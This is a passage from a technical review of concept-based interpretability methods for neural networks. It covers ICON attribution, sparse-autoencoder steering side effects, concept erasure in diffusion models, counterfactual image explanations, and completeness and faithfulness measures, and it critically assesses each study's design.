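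ICON then divides the variance of each Hu among the original concepts. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. Summed over all the pairs, the shares satisfy

Σ importance(concept) + importance(outcome) + unexplained = 1.

The order matters when concepts are correlated. Both cases below use a layer with a single activation and two concepts with a correlation of 0.8. In the first, the activation depends only on concept 1 and noise, in equal parts. In the second, it is the equally weighted sum of the two concepts, without noise.

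| What the activation encodes | Variance explained by each concept alone | Credit from ICON |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 only | 50% and 32% | 50% and 0% |
| Both concepts equally | 90% and 90% | 90% and 10% |

In the first case, ICON correctly gives concept 2 no credit. In the second, chance differences in the sample determine which concept comes first, and that concept gets nine times the credit of the other. Rane and colleagues openly acknowledge that they chose a rule that reduces false alarms because they can't tell from the data which concept accounts for the shared variance.

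They tested the rule on simulated pictures, where they knew the right answer. Of 100 labelled concepts, only 15 affected the pictures. Another 60 had no effect but were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (completely wrong):

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
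| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to concepts with no effect increased by a factor of 8 to 12 with a linear probe, but by at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON's error levelled off with about 250 labelled pictures, which matters in medicine, where labels are scarce.

The simulation's design favours ICON's rule, however, because the 15 concepts that affected the pictures were independent of one another. Any variance shared between two concepts therefore belonged to the stronger one. The test included no network that used two correlated concepts, which is the case where the rule fails.

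The skin cancer experiment described earlier used artefacts the network had never seen, but Rane and colleagues also checked that ICON detects a shortcut the network did learn. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma pictures that contained a microscope lens from 0 to 90 per cent. Among the networks trained with the lens, the accuracy that depended on it rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. Across all ten, the lens's share of what all the concepts and classes explained in the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent, as measured by ICON.

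They audited all ten networks on pictures in which the lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. This was sensible because if the two nearly coincided, an effect of the lens could be wrongly attributed to the diagnosis.

For a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variation in the output to age and left 22 per cent unexplained by the listed concepts. A linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. To find out which was right, Rane and colleagues tested whether the predictions depended on each of eight concepts once age and the other seven were known. They found a clear dependence on the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol, the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age. They found no clear dependence on any of the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly.

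That is good independent support, although ICON has limits. It detects only linear relationships, so its unexplained share could come from a missing concept or from one that the network encodes non-linearly. This share was about 80 per cent or more in the hidden layers of the skin cancer networks. ICON also measures how much a concept varies within a layer, not how much it affects the output. A user has to follow a concept through the layers to see whether the network keeps it. The lens appeared in the early layers of both a clean network and one with the shortcut, but lasted to the output only in the network with the shortcut.

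### When is the overlap the finding?

Separating two vectors makes sense when the concepts can occur apart and the overlap comes from the probe pictures. The best way to check the source of the overlap is to hold one concept constant, as with the red triangles, here by comparing aeroplanes in the sky with empty sky. If the overlap disappears, the new vectors are the ones to use, without a penalty. If it remains, the network probably represents the concepts with shared activations, and a user who wants to understand the network should report that.

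Some of this overlap is correct, as with "animal" and "mammal", and separating the vectors would hide a relationship the network has learned. In other cases, the overlap is a fault that the user needs to see. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recalls the word-vector result that "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "homemaker". An engineer who wants to change the gender in a sentence without changing the job has good reason to separate the two directions, but an auditor looking for bias should leave them as they are, because making them perpendicular would make the model look fairer without changing its predictions.

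When two concepts, such as "aeroplane" and "sky", always occur together in the images, the penalty still produces a pair of perpendicular directions, but the images can't determine which pair is correct. A single label, "aeroplane in the sky", is then better than two separate ones.

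## If two concepts are represented separately, can each be changed alone?

A layer can store tense and sentiment in separate features, but changing the tense feature may still change the sentiment of the model's output, because later layers can mix the two. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for this in two language models. They first checked whether features represent known concepts separately, then altered the features and measured which concepts changed.

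### Four concepts in every sentence

They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, a set of rules that fills sentence templates with words. Every sentence has labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. With the grammar, they could vary how often two values, such as "positive" and "science", occurred together in the training sentences, while keeping the concepts unrelated in the test sentences.

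The models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, used without retraining. Linear probes learned each concept value from labels. Several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including ReLU, TopK and SpaDE, learned without labels. Another kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences.

The first measure takes the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept value in training and averages those correlations on the test sentences. It equals 1 if a single feature tracks each value perfectly. The second measure, disentanglement, starts from classifiers that predict the concepts from all the features. If pᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's importance that goes to concept j, its disentanglement is

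Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ,

with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. With four concepts, a feature that matters for only one of them scores 1, a feature that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0. A matching score for each concept is close to 1 when a single feature carries it.

By these measures, the autoencoders separated the concepts well. Most features responded to one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from the features. But each concept was spread over many features. Giving a probe more than about ten features generally helped little, but with ReLU autoencoders the gains hadn't leveled off even at 50.

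The probes matched the concepts better than any autoencoder until the correlation between two values reached about 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even at a nominal correlation of 1. At that setting, some positive sentences were still not about science, because the grammar drew sentiment evenly for the other domains. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that concepts which always occur together can't be told apart.

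### Steering one feature at a time

For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. If z lists the features of an activation a, the steered activation is

ã = decode(z with zᵢ = 5 max zᵢ) + (a − decode(z)).

The term in the second brackets adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that any change comes from the steering. A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

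Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when they steered the top feature for value i. They defined two scores:

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Selectivity is high if the feature changes little besides its target, and independence is high if other concepts' features barely change that target. Both sums leave out i itself and the other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more like news should make it less like science. The scores can exceed 1 because the denominator omits the target's own change. A selectivity of 0.5 means the changes in unrelated values add up to twice the intended change.

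These are the averages for the three autoencoders they scored, at a low and a high correlation between "positive" and "science":

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
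| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering did raise the target, and a few concepts scored well, with the best reaching 1.67 for independence and 1.29 for selectivity. The averages look worse than they are because the side effects are summed over many values. If steering can disturb eight unrelated values, a selectivity of 0.3 means that each moves about 40 per cent as far as the target on average, which is still a large side effect for features that looked almost perfectly separate.

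Training the autoencoders on more strongly correlated sentences had no consistent effect. It made TopK features less selective in Pythia and more selective in Gemma. Correlations in the autoencoder's training data are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the side effects.

A poor choice of features doesn't explain these results either. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that detect a concept in a text are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with features chosen by gradient, or how strongly each feature affects the final probe. These features had larger effects but were slightly less selective.

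The final probe may be a weak point. On ordinary sentences, it responded only to the concept it was meant to detect, and Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the side effects come from the features rather than the probe. But setting a feature to five times its usual maximum produces activations unlike any the probe was trained on. Steering along random vectors of the same length would show how much any push of that size changes the probe's output.

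Other recent tests also find side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering the same feature can push the output in different directions in different contexts. Simple statistics of a feature partly predict this, but the useful statistics vary between models and dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that few features change the output along one stable direction. Scores used to choose features can be poor estimates of the effect of steering them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the median size of one score was 130 to 400 times that of the steering effect, and the score had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested.

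### Additive effects can still have side effects

Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once to test whether the side effects arise because features interfere with each other. They call the features disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the effects of steering each alone.

A small example shows why disjoint features needn't be selective. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the feature for past tense and the second is the feature for positive sentiment, so the features are perpendicular and share nothing. The rest of the model computes

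past tense = 2a₁ + 4a₂

positive sentiment = a₁ + 5a₂.

| | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise the tense feature by 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Raise the sentiment feature by 1 | +4 | +5 |
| Raise both by 1 | +6 | +6 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the features are disjoint. Yet the sentiment feature changes tense twice as much as the tense feature does. The selectivity of the tense feature is 2/1 = 2, but the independence of past tense is only 2/4 = 0.5.

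The real features behaved like this, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 between the predicted sum and the actual joint effect for every autoencoder, model and correlation tested. For the sparse shift autoencoders, this follows mathematically, because they work on the final layer, where the probe is also applied, and both the decoder and the probe are linear. The other autoencoders steer a middle layer, which is followed by non-linear layers, so their additivity is an empirical result. Two features can therefore occupy separate parts of latent space without having separate effects, and the only way to tell whether their effects are separate is to measure the output.

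Additivity also lets us reduce the side effects of one change by making another. In the example, raising the tense feature by 5 and lowering the sentiment feature by 1 changes tense by 10 − 4 = 6 and sentiment by 5 − 5 = 0. This works only for side effects that someone has measured, and only if the effects grow in proportion to the change as well as add.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much less varied than ordinary text and that they tested only four concepts, all categorical. Testing more concepts would probably reveal more side effects, since each feature could disturb more values.

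### Removing a concept from an image generator

Side effects are a practical problem when removing a concept from a model. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied this in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, using diffusion models, which generate a picture from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. For example, someone might want a model to stop drawing horses but still draw donkeys.

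They define the region of "horse" as the activations, in one layer at one step, of all prompts that produce a picture of a horse. The overlap κ is the fraction of this region's volume that other concepts also occupy, after every region has grown by a fixed radius. Their theorem gives a minimum for the damage to other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse, and γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations for other concepts. L limits how quickly the probability of a concept can change as the activations move. If κ = 0.8 and L = 0.01, removing horses completely requires an average shift of at least 80. Allowing them to appear half the time reduces the minimum to 40. If there is any overlap, no method can remove horses completely and leave everything else unchanged.

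The proof relies heavily on the assumption that an edit to remove horses must move every activation in the horse region, including those from donkey prompts that would never have produced a horse. Wang and colleagues found such shifts in the six methods they checked. One method moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbouring concepts and 3.1 for unrelated ones. But these results don't show that every possible method must do the same, so the measurements are more convincing than the claim of impossibility.

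They tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. An image classifier checked about 200 pictures for each target and type of prompt. Direct prompts named the target. Indirect prompts only hinted at it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". Other prompts named neighbouring concepts. These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | Direct prompts that no longer show the target | Indirect prompts that still show it | Neighbours preserved, relative to the original model |
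|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method removed more than 90 per cent of the targets and also preserved more than 80 per cent of the neighbours. A method that switches off features of a sparse autoencoder fell short of both thresholds, removing 78.4 per cent and preserving 59.0 per cent on the four targets it covered. Methods that remove targets thoroughly still differ a lot in how many neighbours they preserve. AdvUnlearn removed nearly as much as STEREO and preserved four times as many neighbours.

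Damage also grew with overlap. STEREO preserved 32 per cent of the neighbours of "castle", which had an estimated overlap of 0.27, but only 2 per cent of the neighbours of "dog", which had an overlap of 0.89. The trend was much weaker for five other targets, where preservation, averaged over four methods, fell from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

The choice of neighbours exaggerates the damage. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "mare" and "foal". A model that can't draw dogs shouldn't draw puppies, so part of the loss is what the user asked for. The choice of neighbours also inflates the overlap. "Mare" alone gives "horse" an overlap of 0.78, and adding all the other neighbours raises it only to 0.81. Donkeys are a fairer test of unwanted damage, and a useful measure would count them separately from mares.

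### Changing the concept in the picture

Steering and removal both alter the model's internals, so the result depends on the method as well as on the concept. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change the concept in the input instead. Given a photograph of someone with brown hair whom a classifier labels as young, an image generator turns the hair grey and the classifier judges the new picture. For a concept and an output that are both either 0 or 1, they compute the probability of sufficiency:

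P(output would be 1 if we set the concept to 1 | concept = 0 and output = 0).

Their framework also requires a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, because "changing one concept alone" is ambiguous. In their model, make-up affects whether a nose looks pointed and whether eyebrows look arched. For young women without make-up whom a classifier had rated as unattractive, adding make-up changed the rating with probability 0.41 if the nose and eyebrows could change too, and 0.35 if they stayed as they were. Either figure may be right, depending on whether the user wants the effect of make-up as people wear it or the effect with everything else held fixed.

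Grey hair was enough to change the age classifier's output from "young" to "old" for 58 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women. Glasses were enough for only 0.2 per cent of people. An auditor might well want to investigate the difference between men and women.

Among people without arched eyebrows whom the classifier had rated unattractive, a step towards arched eyebrows raised the "attractive" output for 99.5 per cent of women and 97.7 per cent of men, according to the TCAV scores. But adding arched eyebrows to the pictures changed the rating for only 3.4 per cent of young women and 0.3 per cent of young men. Removing them from those who had them changed it for 8.5 and 21.4 per cent respectively.

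The low figures for adding arched eyebrows don't by themselves contradict TCAV, because the output can rise slightly without changing the decision. The finding that removing arched eyebrows helped more often than adding them is harder to reconcile with TCAV. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the CAV had picked up other concepts that accompany arched eyebrows.

The generator has a similar weakness, since it learned from the same photographs and may change more than the eyebrows. Its pictures of grey-haired people were also relatively poor, which may have affected the age results. The causal model is another source of error because a language model chose the direction of many of its links. Bjøru and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept.

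### Which concepts carry the effect?

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measure causal effects inside a network that they partly rebuild. In their design, CCW-Net, they keep a trained network up to its last hidden layer, add a layer of labelled concepts and train a new final stage that receives only those concepts. To find out how much each concept matters, they replace its activations with those from a comparable example and record the change in the output. The main score is

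share carried by active concepts = Σ_active |effect| / Σ_all |effect|,

where a concept is active if its label says that it is present.

Training can also include one penalty that encourages the active concepts to produce the output by themselves and another that encourages their effects to add up. A third penalty discourages the output from changing when an absent concept is switched on. This is odd because if a car's controller uses the concept "left turn", switching it on while the car drives straight should change the steering.

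In a simulated aircraft, the active concepts carried 94.5 per cent of the effect with the penalties and 88.1 per cent without them. In an earlier design with a similar concept layer, they carried only 50.0 per cent. All three networks had a disentanglement of at least 0.998, so here, as in Mueller and colleagues' results, near-perfect separation of the concepts is weak evidence of what drives the output. The accuracy of the concept predictions is no better a guide. It hardly changed when Rountree and colleagues made 10 per cent of the concept labels wrong, but the share carried by active concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent.

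On the 200 bird species, the active concepts carried 91.3 per cent of the effect in CCW-Net, trained without the penalties, and 41.6 per cent in a concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck model's explanations could still be right, because the absence of a concept can also be evidence. For example, the absence of a crest is good evidence that a bird is not a cardinal. CCW-Net can also perform worse. In a driving game, its error in imitating the original controller was about 28 times that of the earlier design, although both could complete the track. Because the final stage is new, these results describe the rebuilt network, and an auditor can't use them to determine which concepts the original one used.

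### Can the concepts reproduce the output?

Every concept in an explanation may affect the output, and the list may still omit the most important one. Kůr and colleagues therefore study completeness: how closely the best possible function of the listed concepts could reproduce the network's output. Their results apply to methods that can turn concepts back into an activation, as a sparse autoencoder does. If the rest of the network receives this reconstruction in place of the original activation, then

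completeness error ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most by which the later layers can magnify a change. For a single logit computed by a final linear layer, L is the length of the weight vector. If that length is 2 and the reconstruction is typically off by 0.5, the logit is typically off by at most 1.

The bound is conservative. In a ResNet-50, the output error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier in the network. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output, so an imperfect reconstruction can still preserve what matters for the prediction.

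But completeness can't show that the concepts have the right names, or even that they are the right concepts. If size and brightness together reproduce the output, so do their sum and their difference, because each pair can be computed from the other. Completeness also allows the output to be any function of the concepts, however complicated, whereas a user who sees a list of concepts with importance scores will probably add up the scores.

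Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether that simple sum works. For each class i, they compute

ŷᵢ = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k)

and compare the result with the network's output for all classes. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, both favour the same class, but the error is 0.3.

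They first tested whether each measure scored a random explanation worse than a perfect one. Two earlier measures failed. One never used the importance scores, so it still gave a perfect score when they were replaced with random numbers. The other trains a small neural network to turn concepts into an output, and that network can make up for a bad explanation. With this measure, agreement on the top class rose from 9 to 98 per cent when the whole explanation was random. With Kumar and Ahuja's measure, the error rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.86 with random importance scores and 0.88 with everything random.

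They then compared seven methods that find concepts without labels, using five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that recognises objects. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. Another method, ICE, matched the network's top class for 98.9 per cent of the pictures but had an error of 0.628, so its explanations were very inaccurate about the network's scores for the other classes. On a network that estimates age from a face, the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.7 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for the only other applicable method.

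Kumar and Ahuja reject the more common test, which deletes the most important concepts and measures how much worse the network performs. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and it can produce activations that don't occur in practice, on which the network may behave erratically. The same objection applies to steering a feature at five times its maximum. Their test avoids this by leaving the activations unchanged, but it works only for the final layer, where the network's output is a weighted sum. It also can't replace a test of whether people understand the concepts, because the network's own final weights would get a perfect score as an explanation.
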